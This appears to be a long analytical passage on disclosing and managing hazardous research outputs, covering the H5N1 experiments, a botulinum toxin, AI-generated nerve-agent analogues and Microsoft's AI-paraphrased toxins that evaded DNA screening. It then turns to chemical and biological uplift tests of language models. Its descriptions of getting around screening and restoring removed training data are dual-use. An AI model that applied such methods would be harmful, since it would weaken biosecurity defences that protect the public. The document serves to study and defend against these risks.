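The dispute also showed how uncertain a comparison of harms and benefits can be. By January 2012 laboratories had confirmed 577 human cases of H5N1, 340 (59%) of them fatal. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* collects the objections to this death rate. The virologist Peter Palese argued that it was too high because it counted only people sick enough to go to hospital. Another group estimated that 1 or 2% of people exposed to the virus had been infected, which would mean many uncounted mild cases and a far lower death rate.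 Two other researchers defended a range of 30 to 80%. The disagreement has limited importance, because the 1918 influenza killed tens of millions of people with a death rate of perhaps 2 or 3%. It mattered at least as much whether the altered virus was as lethal as the natural one, and whether it would spread between people as it did between ferrets.

The board also acted late, after Fouchier had announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011 and editors and reviewers had seen the papers. According to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, nobody had previously withheld the results of approved, publicly funded research after they were submitted to a journal. In January 2012, flu researchers agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year. That March, the US government introduced a policy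 under which funding agencies would check for this kind of risk before and during a project, while they could still change the experiment.

### A toxin without an antidote

In 2013 researchers at the California Department of Public Health reported a new botulinum toxin in bacteria from an infant with botulism. Botulinum toxins are the most poisonous substances known. Doctors treat patients with antitoxins, antibodies that stop the toxin from working, and scientists sort the toxins into types by which antitoxin neutralises them. None of the existing antitoxins appeared to work on this one, including a US Army product made to cover all seven known types. The team named it type H, the first new type in about forty years.

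The team described the toxin in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* but kept its genetic sequence out of the public database. The journal agreed after the researchers consulted several US government agencies. The team intended to release the sequence once an effective antitoxin existed. This plan was clearer than the NSABB's because it tied the end of secrecy to a specific event that scientists could work towards.

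The claim that the toxin was a new type was wrong. As *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins* explains, genetic analysis showed that it was a hybrid of two known types, A and F, and a second study found that existing antitoxins did neutralise it, though less efficiently than they neutralise the standard toxins. Many scientists now call it type FA. *The Novel Clostridial Neurotoxin Produced by Strain IBCA10-7060* also describes later tests in which a combination of research antitoxins worked. US government scientists published the sequence in late 2014, after about a year of secrecy.

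It was reasonable for the California team to be cautious while it believed that no treatment would work. But other laboratories needed the sequence or the bacteria to check that belief, so withholding them made it harder to discover that the caution was unnecessary. Evaluators have the same problem when they withhold an artifact because it appears very dangerous. At least one independent group should have access to it, or nobody can correct a mistaken estimate of the danger.

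### Forty thousand predicted poisons

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in Raleigh, North Carolina, uses software to look for drugs for rare diseases. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss federal institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, invited the company to speak at a conference it organised in 2021. The organisers wanted to know how someone might misuse drug-discovery AI. Brackmann and colleagues observe that speakers at these conferences often feel encouraged to consider beforehand how their own work could be misused. Sean Ekins, the company's chief executive, and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist there, had never thought about such misuse before.

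In the company's system, MegaSyn, a generative model trained on existing substances proposes drug-like molecules. Predictive models then estimate what each molecule would do in the body, and the resulting score guides the generative model towards better proposals. Normally a molecule gains points for a predicted effect on the disease and loses points for predicted toxicity. Urbina changed the scoring so that predicted toxicity also gained points, and directed the search towards substances similar to VX, a nerve agent that can kill a person with a dose of a few milligrams.

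The system took under six hours to produce 40,000 molecules that scored above the team's threshold. Urbina and colleagues reported running it on a company server, but Urbina told Radiolab's *40,000 Recipes for Murder* (2022) that he had used a 2015 Mac. Either way, the computing cost almost nothing. The molecules included VX and several other known chemical weapons, none of which had been in the training data. The team identified these by looking up the structures in public databases. Many of the other molecules were new, and the models predicted that some would be more toxic than VX.

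Since nobody made any of the molecules, the only check on the results was that the system had proposed some real nerve agents it had not been trained on. This is good evidence that it was searching among the right kinds of substance, but weak evidence about any particular new one. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that Urbina and Ekins also decided not to use the computer to narrow the list. They were uncomfortable with what they had already done. Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist at Emory University, thought they were right to stop once they had demonstrated the threat.

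The team then had to decide whether to tell anyone. Urbina told Radiolab he had worried that a paper could "inspire instead of prevent". But the tools were freely available, he and Ekins had found no published discussion of the danger, and they thought others might already be trying the same thing. They gave the talk and wrote a short paper with two weapons control specialists, Filippa Lentzos of King's College London and Cédric Invernizzi of Spiez Laboratory.

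Several people reviewed the paper for security before it appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022. Ekins recalls in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, a set of slides for a later talk, that Spiez Laboratory approved the paper before the team submitted it. The authors had already left out some details, and the journal's editor and reviewers then removed more. Publication took five months, and the journal published the paper by accident before telling the authors. The paper explained the general approach, gave the number of molecules and compared their predicted toxicity with that of VX. It left out the new structures and the details of the method, though the peer reviewers could see the method details.

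Later that month the team briefed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Security Council by video. The officials asked whether the list was secure, and then whether they could have it. Ekins refused, as he did when other scientists asked. He told Radiolab that if he shared the list, chemists would look for the molecules that were easiest to make, and he did not want to be responsible for that.

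His refusal probably kept little from the US government, which has chemists and programmers who could repeat the work. But it avoided creating a copy that the company could not control. The company alone still judged how dangerous its list was and how well to protect it, with no outside body to inspect either decision.

Experts disagreed about whether the paper had been needed. Urbina told Chemistry World that he had never seen a chemistry paper on using machine learning to generate toxic substances that included a section on misuse. Shahar Avin, a researcher at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told the magazine that he was less surprised by the finding than by the drug-discovery community's shock at it. In his slides, Ekins credits the paper with increasing engagement on the problem but asks whether it should have happened at all. He recommends weighing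 benefits against risks before such work starts and having a plan for the data, though his own team settled most of these matters after generating the list of molecules.

### From a predicted poison to a weapon

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, thought the paper was too alarmist. She told Scientific American that past programmes had repeatedly failed to achieve in practice what seemed possible in theory. Scientists who tried to make known agents slightly more harmful often failed. On Radiolab, she compared the 40,000 molecules to lists of ingredients for very elaborate cakes, which only an exceptional chef with a full kitchen could bake. She also argued that restricting access to the software would be premature unless someone showed that it made weapons easier to develop.

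von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, called the fear of AI-designed chemical weapons unreasonable, partly because the world already has plenty of such weapons. This agrees with the point by Brackmann and colleagues that a poisoner would find the older agents easier. A new molecule would mainly interest someone who had a special reason to avoid the known ones.

The predictions also deserve some scepticism, because any model that predicts toxicity rates some molecules too high and others too low. A search for the highest scores tends to collect the molecules rated too high, so the error rate at the top of the list is probably higher than when the company screens ordinary drug candidates. Urbina acknowledged in an interview with The Verge that there would be false positives, but he thought the models were good enough that some of the molecules would be more potent than VX. Both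 could easily be true, because even if only 1% of the list were as toxic as predicted, that would be 400 molecules. However, nobody could tell which 400 without making and testing them, and an attacker who could do that would already be very capable.

Elana Fertig, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, replied that generating so many candidates quickly could still speed up developing a weapon. It would save time at the first step, though the later steps usually take much longer. Radiolab's hosts raised a better objection to the cake analogy by pointing out that exceptional chefs exist. A government with a weapons laboratory has the skills that an amateur lacks and might find a list of new ideas useful.

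The practical barriers may also have fallen since 2022. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences*, a 2026 review, still lists specialised equipment, regulated ingredients and hands-on experience as limits on misuse, but describes AI models as gradually weakening them. It cites evaluations on creating biological threats, which found that the information was already accessible but that language models helped with troubleshooting and with practical knowledge that non-experts had lacked. *The Blurred Lines Between New Psychoactive Substances and Potential Chemical Weapons* expresses more doubt, because AI systems learn from existing knowledge and their new designs may be impossible to make.

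Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's objection is a convincing reason not to treat the list as 40,000 weapons, but a less convincing reason to publish it. Withholding the structures took almost nothing away from readers, who could understand the warning without them, so it was reasonable even if the chance of misuse was small. Restrictions on drug-discovery software are harder to justify because they would burden many researchers who are trying to cure diseases.

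### What deletion achieves

Urbina and colleagues told Radiolab in 2022 that Urbina had encrypted their list of toxic molecules and was keeping it on a computer with no internet connection. They also wrote that they could easily erase the molecules but "cannot delete the knowledge of how to recreate them", which some people take to mean that they destroyed the list.

Deleting an artifact reduces risk by roughly the chance that the stored copy would have reached someone dangerous, multiplied by the chance that this person could not have obtained an equivalent another way. Suppose a file has a 2% chance of reaching a capable attacker while the evaluator keeps it. If the attacker had a 95% chance of producing an equivalent anyway, deletion lowers the risk by 2% × 5%, or 0.1 percentage points. If the attacker had only a 5% chance, deletion lowers it by 1.9 points, nineteen times as much. These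 numbers are invented, but the benefit of deletion can easily differ this much between an artifact that is simple to reproduce and one that is not.

The list of toxic molecules was fairly easy to recreate. Urbina told The Verge that someone with programming and machine-learning skills could probably build a similar system in a good weekend, using free software and public data, but that a person who knew nothing about chemistry would probably generate molecules of little use. The details that the journal removed may have delayed an imitator slightly, but the most important part was the idea, which the paper was meant to publicise.

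The H5N1 and botulinum results were harder to reproduce. Repeating the flu experiments took a high-security laboratory, trained virologists and months of work with animals. The new toxin came from a single patient's infection, so nobody could have recreated it by running a program. In both cases, withholding the details would have slowed an outsider down considerably, at least until other researchers made similar discoveries or the details leaked.

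How much deletion helps also depends on the attacker. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* divides potential attackers by their resources. People with no training in chemistry or machine learning could do little with a list of structures. Governments could rebuild the data and models, so deleting someone else's copy would hardly slow them down. The remaining attackers are committed groups with moderate resources, such as Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Such a group might gain something from a stolen list if it had competent chemists but nobody who could adapt a generative model. AI systems that write software are making that combination less common, which further reduces the value of deletion.

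Deleting a dangerous output matters less if the evaluator never refines it. A raw list of 40,000 predictions is easy to replace, but a shortlist of the most promising molecules, with notes on how to make them or laboratory results, would take months of expert work and be far more useful to a thief. Urbina and Ekins avoided creating such a shortlist by stopping after the first run. If an evaluator has already created one, destroying it will reduce the risk much more than destroying the raw output, provided no copies survive in logs or backups.

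Deleting the list is better than keeping it, although keeping it has some use. According to Radiolab, the list was on Urbina's computer partly so that officials could compare a suspicious substance with it in an emergency, such as someone else recreating the molecules and starting to make them. But a new run of the software would supply a similar list within a day. For the same reason, deleting the list would protect the public only a little, but even a small reduction in risk is worthwhile when the company would lose almost nothing.

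The decision is harder for rare artifacts. If the California researchers had destroyed their bacteria and the sequence, nobody could have shown that existing antitoxins worked, and doctors might still believe that the toxin was untreatable. When an artifact is hard to recreate and may help develop a defence or correct an error, it makes more sense to store it securely and give a few independent researchers access. Protein designers later built a formal tiered-access system for this purpose.

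### The law on a design nobody has made

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, forbids member states to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep or use chemical weapons. Any toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless the owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine, research or protection against chemical weapons, and holds a type and amount that fit that purpose. The Convention also lists particular chemicals to determine what governments must declare and what inspectors check, but the prohibition covers unlisted chemicals too.

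This definition avoids a weakness of laws that cover only the substances they name. *The Blurred Lines Between New Psychoactive Substances and Potential Chemical Weapons* warns that AI could help people design opioids that existing drug laws do not cover. But inspections and trade controls based on the Convention's lists could still miss a new nerve agent.

However, the Convention does not require anyone to declare or destroy a list of molecules like Urbina's. It defines a toxic chemical by the harm it does through its action on living things, and a design on a computer has no such action. The Convention forbids developing chemical weapons, but it does not define "develop". Designing a molecule in order to make a weapon would probably count as the start of development, and helping someone else to do so is also forbidden. The same file could therefore be lawful research or evidence of a weapons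 programme, depending on why it was made.

The Convention binds governments, which must pass criminal laws that apply to individuals. In the United States, it is a crime to knowingly develop a chemical weapon. Another federal law makes it a crime to distribute information about making weapons of mass destruction with the intention that someone use it in a violent crime. Neither law appears to apply to a team that designs toxic molecules as a warning and keeps them secret. But these laws also do little about an evaluator who stores a list of such molecules carelessly or publishes it without intending harm.

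Export laws can apply even when nobody intends harm. During the H5N1 dispute, the Dutch government told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his revised paper to *Science* in the United States. He applied under protest and received the licence in April 2012. An evaluator who sends a dangerous design to a colleague abroad may need similar permission, although many countries exempt information that is already public or comes from basic research.

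US law treats information about nuclear weapons much more strictly. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 covers all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, whatever their source, except what the government has declassified. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because, on the government's reading, it is secret from the moment someone works it out, even if a private citizen does so using public sources. Disclosing it is a crime if the person intends to harm the United States or help a foreign country, or has reason to believe the disclosure will.

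The government tested this reading in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland about how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had relied on public documents and interviews. A federal judge temporarily blocked publication, but the government dropped the case six months later after a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information. No higher court decided whether the Constitution allows the government to control private work in this way.

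Until a court decides otherwise, an evaluator in the United States should assume that the rule applies to designs an AI system produces. Ekins was free to keep his list of molecules and refuse to give it to the White House, but a company whose model produced a workable nuclear weapon design could not count on the same freedom. It would need to agree with the government before the test on who could see the output and where to store it.

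## Redesigned toxins and managed access to dangerous data, 2023 to 2026

Urbina and Ekins themselves decided who could see their list of predicted poisons and how to guard it. In the autumn of 2023, two Microsoft scientists produced a similar collection of redesigned toxins that DNA companies' security checks would miss. The companies updated their checks within weeks, but the scientists then spent well over a year deciding what to publish. They gave the sensitive data to an outside body, which now decides who may see it.

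### Paraphrasing a toxin

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, wanted a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity that he was helping to organise for October 2023. He asked Bruce Wittmann, a protein engineer at Microsoft, whether free AI tools could rewrite a known toxin so that DNA companies would no longer recognise it.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 kinds. Their order determines the shape the chain folds into, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. A typical protein has about 300 amino acids, so there are 20<sup>300</sup> possible chains of that length, and quite different chains can fold into similar shapes. On the Microsoft Research Podcast, Wittmann compared protein-design models to image generators. Just as an image generator asked for a cartoon of a dog produces a new picture on a familiar theme, a protein model given a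 shape produces a new chain that should fold into it.

Horvitz and Wittmann called this "paraphrasing", because the protein's sequence changes while its function should stay the same. It is a problem for DNA companies because their screening software looks for similarity to known sequences. Wittmann generated thousands of versions of ricin, a poison from castor beans, and Horvitz asked two large suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, to test them. The versions passed both companies' software. According to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025), Jake Beal, whose team at RTX BBN Technologies develops screening software, entered 10,000 altered versions of a toxin and the program caught almost none of them.

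### From ricin to seventy-two proteins

Ricin might have been unusually easy to disguise, and an update that caught redesigned versions of it might have missed those of other proteins. The team therefore extended the test to 62 toxins, most of them under export control, and ten viral proteins. It added the viral proteins because they often have several functions and less freedom to change shape. AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) gives the total as 76,080 redesigned sequences, made with three open-source models, or just over 1,000 for each original protein.

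The main account of the results is a paper in *Science*, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used software to predict the shape of each design, without making any of the proteins. They gave each design two scores, one for confidence in the prediction and one for how closely the predicted shape matched the original. Designs that scored well on both were the most likely to work. The researchers concentrated on these because a design that folds into the wrong shape is probably harmless, so it matters little if the screening software misses it.

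The team ran the designs through four screening tools. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* reports that the tools recognised nearly all of the proteins in their natural forms, but their results on the redesigned versions varied widely. Wittmann said on the podcast that some of the original tools flagged "barely anything", even among the most plausible designs. The updated software's 97% detection rate is an average, according to *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, the team's preprint of December 2024. About 3% of the riskiest designs still passed, and some tools probably let through more.

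Nobody knows how many of the designs that passed would be poisonous. A later laboratory study put harmless proteins through the same kind of redesign and tested whether they still worked. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, describe its findings as reassuring because the design tools may not be good enough to change a protein so much that the updated software misses it and still keep it working. If the same is true of toxins, few of the remaining 3% would work. But the study tested only harmless proteins, and James Diggans of Twist Bioscience pointed out in 2025 that the project's design tools were already two years old. He wanted the exercise repeated every six months.

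### Two weeks to repair, two years to publish

Horvitz first told the heads of the two DNA suppliers, who could check whether the problem was real. He and Wittmann finished a technical report on October 27, 2023, and shared it with a few trusted contacts, some of them in government. According to The Tech, Greg McKelvey Jr., a White House biosecurity official, brought the paper to the workshop and advised Horvitz not to distribute it. Horvitz also consulted Microsoft's security staff, and with their advice he set up a group modeled on the computer emergency response teams that CERT/CC pioneered for software.

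| Date | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Wittmann and Horvitz find that paraphrased ricin passes screening | Microsoft, two DNA suppliers and a few officials and experts |
| One to two weeks later | Developers update the major screening tools against it | The developers as well |
| Up to July 2024 | The group tests and improves the updates on 72 proteins | The group and its advisers |
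| July 2024 | The group presents the flaw and the updates to the DNA industry's consortium | Member companies worldwide |
| December 2024 | The team posts a preprint without the sensitive details | Everyone |
| October 2, 2025 | *Science* publishes the paper | Everyone, with some data for approved researchers only |

Beal and his colleagues had to decide whom they could safely tell. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, they considered anyone with the tools and skill to repeat the experiment within a few hours close enough to the problem to be included. This is a good way to identify people who would learn little from being told, but it doesn't show that they are trustworthy, so the group still needed other reasons to trust each person.

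Beal worked out that his software had been looking for long matches with known toxins. The redesigned versions no longer contained such matches, but they still resembled the originals in ways a program could look for. Wittmann said that all the major screening platforms had an update within a week or two. That first update had only been tried on ricin, and testing whether it worked on other proteins took the next several months. In July 2024 the group told the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an association of DNA makers that now has more than 40 members in ten countries, and showed members where to get the updated software.

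The delay before July was reasonable, because telling the whole industry in November 2023 would have shown dozens of companies how to get dangerous sequences past screening before anyone knew whether the repair worked in general. But it also meant that any company using software from outside the group kept screening with an unrepaired tool for about nine months.

The time from July 2024 to October 2025 is harder to justify as time for repairs. Google's Project Zero gives software users 30 days to install a patch before it publishes the details. The Paraphrase team took more than a year, mostly because its members and advisers couldn't agree on what to print. Wittmann said the team wrote the first paper within a month and expanded it within two, then needed another year and a half or more to decide how to release it. He hoped the next team could follow their example and move faster.

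### How far the name "zero-day" fits

A biosecurity lead at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy called the result the first zero-day for AI and biosecurity. The name fits the screening software because its developers could fix the flaw once they knew about it.

Microsoft concedes that the comparison isn't perfect because the team was looking for weaknesses in advance, not responding to an attack. That reason is weak, since most of the zero-days that Project Zero reports also come from researchers looking in advance. A better reason is that the repair changes only the screening software. The redesigned toxin is still just as poisonous, and its DNA is harder to buy only from suppliers that screen their orders.

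The repair is also less complete than a software patch. A software developer can usually identify the faulty line of code. Diggans said that the screening developers had no fixed list of new threats to add, because the method could paraphrase almost anything they already considered dangerous. They could only raise the chance of catching a design.

Biological screening flaws also tend to appear in many tools at once. Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi, in *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools*, explain that the flaws often come from changes in biological knowledge or from errors in the public databases that developers share. Project Zero can report a flaw privately to one vendor, but a biologist who told only one screening developer would probably leave the others vulnerable. More people therefore have to know about a screening flaw, which makes a leak more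 likely.

Alexanian and her co-authors describe the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, which now coordinates these reports. It keeps a shared definition of which sequences are dangerous, and its members have already responded to the Paraphrase results and to a separate study of split toxins. It has drawn up data-sharing agreements based on those used in computer security and is setting up a permanent working group. *Defining dangerous DNA with the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium (SBRC)*, a fundraising page on Manifund, says the consortium has over 30 member organisations and has classified more than 1.1 million sequences. A permanent group should save the next team from finding and persuading each developer separately, as Horvitz did.

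Biology gives defenders one advantage. Tessa Alexanian, the technical lead at the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), said on the podcast that no biological design can hurt anyone until somebody physically makes it. An exploit can do damage as soon as someone runs it, but a person with a toxin design still has to get the DNA, produce the protein and find a way to use it, and someone could notice at each step.

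### Testing the updates on fragments

The 2024 updates dealt with orders for whole genes, but customers can also order shorter pieces of DNA. Wittmann and colleagues therefore tested whether the updated tools could detect a redesigned toxin from fragments of its sequence. On a computer, they cut 5,505 sequences, most of them redesigned versions that seemed likely to work, into about 700,000 fragments. They added about 170,000 fragments from harmless proteins to measure how often the tools raised false alarms.

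US guidance from 2024 says that screening should recognise dangerous fragments of 200 nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, and recommends that tools recognise fragments of 50 nucleotides by October 2026. Two of the four tools performed well on fragments down to about 50 nucleotides without any change. The third missed many dangerous fragments and the fourth flagged too many harmless ones, but newer versions of both did better.

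At 50 nucleotides the tools still differed considerably. The four scored between about 0.5 and 0.8 on a scale where 1 means every label was right, 0 is no better than chance and −1 means every label was wrong. The researchers warn that a tool that does well against traditional threats may do worse against heavily engineered ones, and that a DNA company may have to choose between them.

These results support the updates but reveal little about their weakest point, the redesigned toxins that had passed screening when whole. The researchers chose only designs that at least three of the four tools had already flagged when whole, which was the right sample for testing whether cutting up a toxin hides it. Many of the researchers work for companies that develop screening software or sell DNA. They have the necessary expertise and access, but a test by people with no stake in the tools would be more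 convincing.

Wittmann and colleagues expect sequence screening to get worse as design models improve. The current tools would be useless against a model that could produce working proteins with little resemblance to natural ones, but most current models can't do this. Researchers are working on software that would predict what an unfamiliar protein does, but none of it is ready to screen customer orders. One scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre also saw predicting which new proteins would be dangerous as a major future challenge.

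### Managed access through IBBIS

The Tech reports that *Science* rejected the team's first submission because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the work. Horvitz said the reviewers wanted details the team had deliberately left out, which didn't surprise him because a malicious reader would also want to reproduce the work.

Restricted access to the bird flu papers had failed partly because no agency would run it. Horvitz's team found IBBIS, a non-profit in Geneva that works on DNA screening, which agreed to hold the team's sensitive data and decide who could have it. The journal accepted this arrangement. Horvitz believes it is the first time a leading scientific journal has formally endorsed tiered access for dangerous information.

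The data are in three tiers, which Alexanian described in order of increasing concern. The first contains the redesigned sequences. The second adds the screening results, showing which sequences the software flagged. The third contains the code for the whole process. Anyone can read the paper and its less sensitive data.

The screening results deserve extra protection because they would remove most of an attacker's uncertainty about which designs the updated software would catch. Without them, someone who ordered one of the riskier designs at random would have about a 3% chance of getting past the software, and each failed order would draw attention to the customer.

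Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes the application procedure. Applicants give IBBIS their name, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Alexanian said that the team based this on the checks DNA companies already make on their customers. Most people with a recognisable institution and a sensible reason should succeed, and the committee mainly looks for grounds to refuse. Rejected applicants are told the reasons and can dispute them. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality before they receive anything.

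Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storage and reviews indefinitely. It modelled this on a long-term study of AI at Stanford University, whose endowment is meant to last as long as the university. The rules also allow IBBIS to release data publicly once it is less dangerous, and set out how to pass the archive to another trusted organisation if IBBIS closes. Urbina's list had no outside keeper and no condition for ending the secrecy.

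But the system isn't fully independent of the people whose data it protects. Alexanian, a senior member of IBBIS, also co-authored the *Science* paper, and Microsoft provided the money. Nothing suggests that this has influenced a decision. Still, the most valuable applicant may be a scientist who thinks the paper is wrong, and that applicant needs a committee with no stake in whether the paper is right.

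A confidentiality agreement also doesn't physically stop anyone from sharing the data. IBBIS can refuse a bad applicant, but it can't recover a file that an approved researcher has lost or copied. Approving more people makes the data more useful, but it also creates more copies to protect.

### What reproducibility requires

Alexanian said the team heard strong arguments from both sides. Some experts thought nobody should ever share such information, because the worst outcome was catastrophic. Others said nobody could build defences without it. The team decided to ask of each item whether publishing it would make it easier to cause harm than public tools already did.

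This question led them to publish more than they had first planned, and the *Science* paper includes much that the December 2024 preprint left out. Alexanian reported that scientists who had signed a set of commitments on responsible protein design welcomed the data, because earlier papers on AI and biosecurity had offered them little evidence. A vague warning is less likely to persuade people who could act on it.

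Judged by the same question, some of the restrictions also seem to achieve little. By Beal's own test, certain people could repeat the experiment in a few hours with open-source software, so IBBIS is guarding something they could make themselves. The restrictions help more against people who lack that skill and against anyone seeking the screening results, which nobody can reproduce without access to the companies' software. The second tier may therefore be more important to protect than the third, although the team placed the code at the top.

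Whether the system is worth copying depends on how well it has handled requests. Horvitz and Alexanian described it in the month the paper appeared, before there was a record to report. The team also deposited the data from its 2026 study of fragments with IBBIS, so it was still using the system in July of that year, but the study doesn't report how many people applied or were approved. IBBIS could settle much of the argument by publishing the number of requests, the share it refused, the usual waiting time and the applicants' countries. The data on countries would show whether scientists in other countries get fair access, which was also a concern in the bird flu dispute.

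Others have begun to apply managed access to the design tools themselves. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) divides the tools into four risk levels. A program that predicts whether two proteins interact would be at the lowest level and need no checks on its users. A model trained on the genomes of dangerous pathogens and checked against laboratory data would be at the highest, and its users would have to document their project and have their institution oversee it. The framework also recommends letting people use a risky model over the internet without giving them a copy. This would have come too late for the Paraphrase models, which anyone could already download.

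### Chemical and biological tests of language models

Horvitz and Wittmann tested specialised design tools, while developers of general language models test how much a model would help a person who wanted a chemical or biological weapon. The developers run these tests before release and publish the results in a model report or system card.

These tests can also produce sensitive outputs. Anthropic's May 2025 report on its Claude 4 models describes a test in which a model had to design DNA fragments that would both get past screening and assemble into a virus. No model could reliably do both. If one had succeeded, the evaluators would have had designs at least as sensitive as the Paraphrase sequences.

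In another of Anthropic's tests, people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others could also use a Claude model without its usual safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. People who used Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those without it, though each group had at most about ten people. Anthropic published the scores and the level that would have worried it. It rightly withheld the plans and the detailed marking guide, since a guide to what makes such a plan good is itself dangerous.

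Readers therefore have to judge the tests from a description. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025) proposed a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations to make those descriptions more useful. Its 28 criteria fall into six categories, which cover the threat a test is meant to measure, how the evaluator built and scored it, how hard the evaluator tried to get the model's best performance, how the model did, how people or other systems did on the same tasks, and what the developer concluded. The standard includes examples that show developers what a good entry looks like.

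*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The developers had written all three before the standard existed. Each report had useful details that the others lacked, but all were weak on examples of the test questions and on the exact test conditions.

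Developers have a partial excuse for not publishing their test questions. A real question about making a weapon may be hazardous, and once it is public, later models may learn the answer from their training data. Developers could still publish a few milder questions of the same type. They have much less excuse for leaving out the test conditions. Disclosing how many attempts the model had, which tools it could use and whether the developer had switched off its refusals would help no one make a weapon. These conditions can change a score a great deal, and without them a reader can't tell whether a low score means that the model was incapable or that the evaluator didn't try very hard.

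OpenAI and Anthropic have since released much stronger models, so the comparison shows reporting practice in early 2025 but is a poor guide to what current models can do. The first version of STREAM covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, and is less suited to trials with human participants. Its criteria measure the quality of the report rather than the evaluation, so a developer could meet all of them by fully describing a poor test. McCaslin and colleagues expect to revise STREAM as evaluation methods improve.

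Outside checks could fill part of the gap. Several developers already share details of their tests privately with organisations such as national AI safety institutes. An institute that has seen the questions can judge whether they are relevant and fairly scored, which no public report can fully establish. But other scientists then have to trust the institute's opinion.

An archive like the one at IBBIS would let more people check. A developer could deposit its questions, marking guides and transcripts there, and the committee could admit qualified critics under a confidentiality agreement. A hash commitment, which keeps a file's contents secret but proves that they haven't changed, would be easier but wouldn't show whether the questions were good. The main obstacle is probably that developers have little reason to invite criticism. A journal could refuse to publish the Paraphrase paper until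 the team made its data available, but a company publishes its own model report, so no journal can set that condition.

### Grading biological data by hazard

IBBIS restricts the results of completed studies. Several proposals from 2026 would intervene earlier, by restricting the data used to train biological AI models. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), an article in *Science*, proposes that governments and research funders limit access to a narrow set of pathogen data that would be especially useful for misuse. It also calls for almost all other biological data to remain open and for governments to review the restrictions regularly.

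Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, proposes managed access on a much larger scale. His memo for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, an American research organisation, covers data on people, crops, livestock and pathogens. Security is one of his aims, but he also argues that keeping US biological data in separate collections that don't work together holds back research and industry. A common system might make data easier to find and use, but it would also put ordinary data under the same access controls as dangerous data, which the approach in the *Science* article is meant to avoid.

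One objection is that withholding data doesn't reliably limit a model. The developers of Evo, a model trained on genetic sequences, left harmful viral data out of its training set. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* reports that users were able to add such data back by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on data they chose. They could do this because the data were public, so the objection is stronger against relying on developers to leave data out than against restricting access to the data. But restrictions can only protect data that haven't already spread, and decades of genetic sequences are in public databases.

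Researchers also complain about the burden of security rules. Center for Genetics and Society's *New NIH security rules for genomic data sets are slowing research* (2026) describes the effects of tighter security for human genetic data at the US National Institutes of Health. Andrew Lynn, a neuroscientist at the University of Louisville, wanted brain scans and questionnaires from a large study of children. He didn't need the genetic data, but the new rules applied to the whole collection, and he learned that he would soon need a specially secured computer system to use any of it.

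Those rules cover human genetic information, so the case is only an analogy. But the *Science* proposal carries a similar practical risk, because a restriction on a few dangerous records can easily spread to everything stored beside them. Funders could reduce this risk by moving the restricted pathogen data to a separate archive before the rules take effect. They could also pay for the secure computers, since a small university laboratory will find them harder to afford than a large company will.

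Wittmann would put less weight on controlling any single model and preferred controls across the whole process, from customer checks to DNA screening. He said on the podcast that a model that can design useful proteins can also design harmful ones, and that a protein, unlike an image, can't be judged by looking at it. The US government had moved in this direction. In 2023 it issued guidance asking the entire biotechnology supply chain to check its customers, and its 2024 framework would have limited federal research money to DNA suppliers that screened their orders. Diggans said in 2025 that the government was rewriting the framework.

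Data restrictions would still add protection that DNA screening can't, because they apply before a design exists and don't depend on recognising it later. They would be most useful for new experimental results that show which changes make a pathogen more dangerous, since nobody can copy these from an old database. Whoever grades such results would need the power to lower a grade as well as raise it, because a danger can prove smaller than it first seemed, as happened with the botulinum toxin.

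## Claude Mythos Preview's exploits and proof without publication, April 2026

The Paraphrase Project published its full evidence two years after its first experiment, long after developers had updated their screening software. Anthropic published its results on Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, after about a month of testing, when over 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. The company wanted to show that the model was too dangerous for a normal release, but most of its evidence would have helped attackers. It instead offered several partial substitutes for that evidence, and enough time has passed to check some of them.

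### What the tests measured

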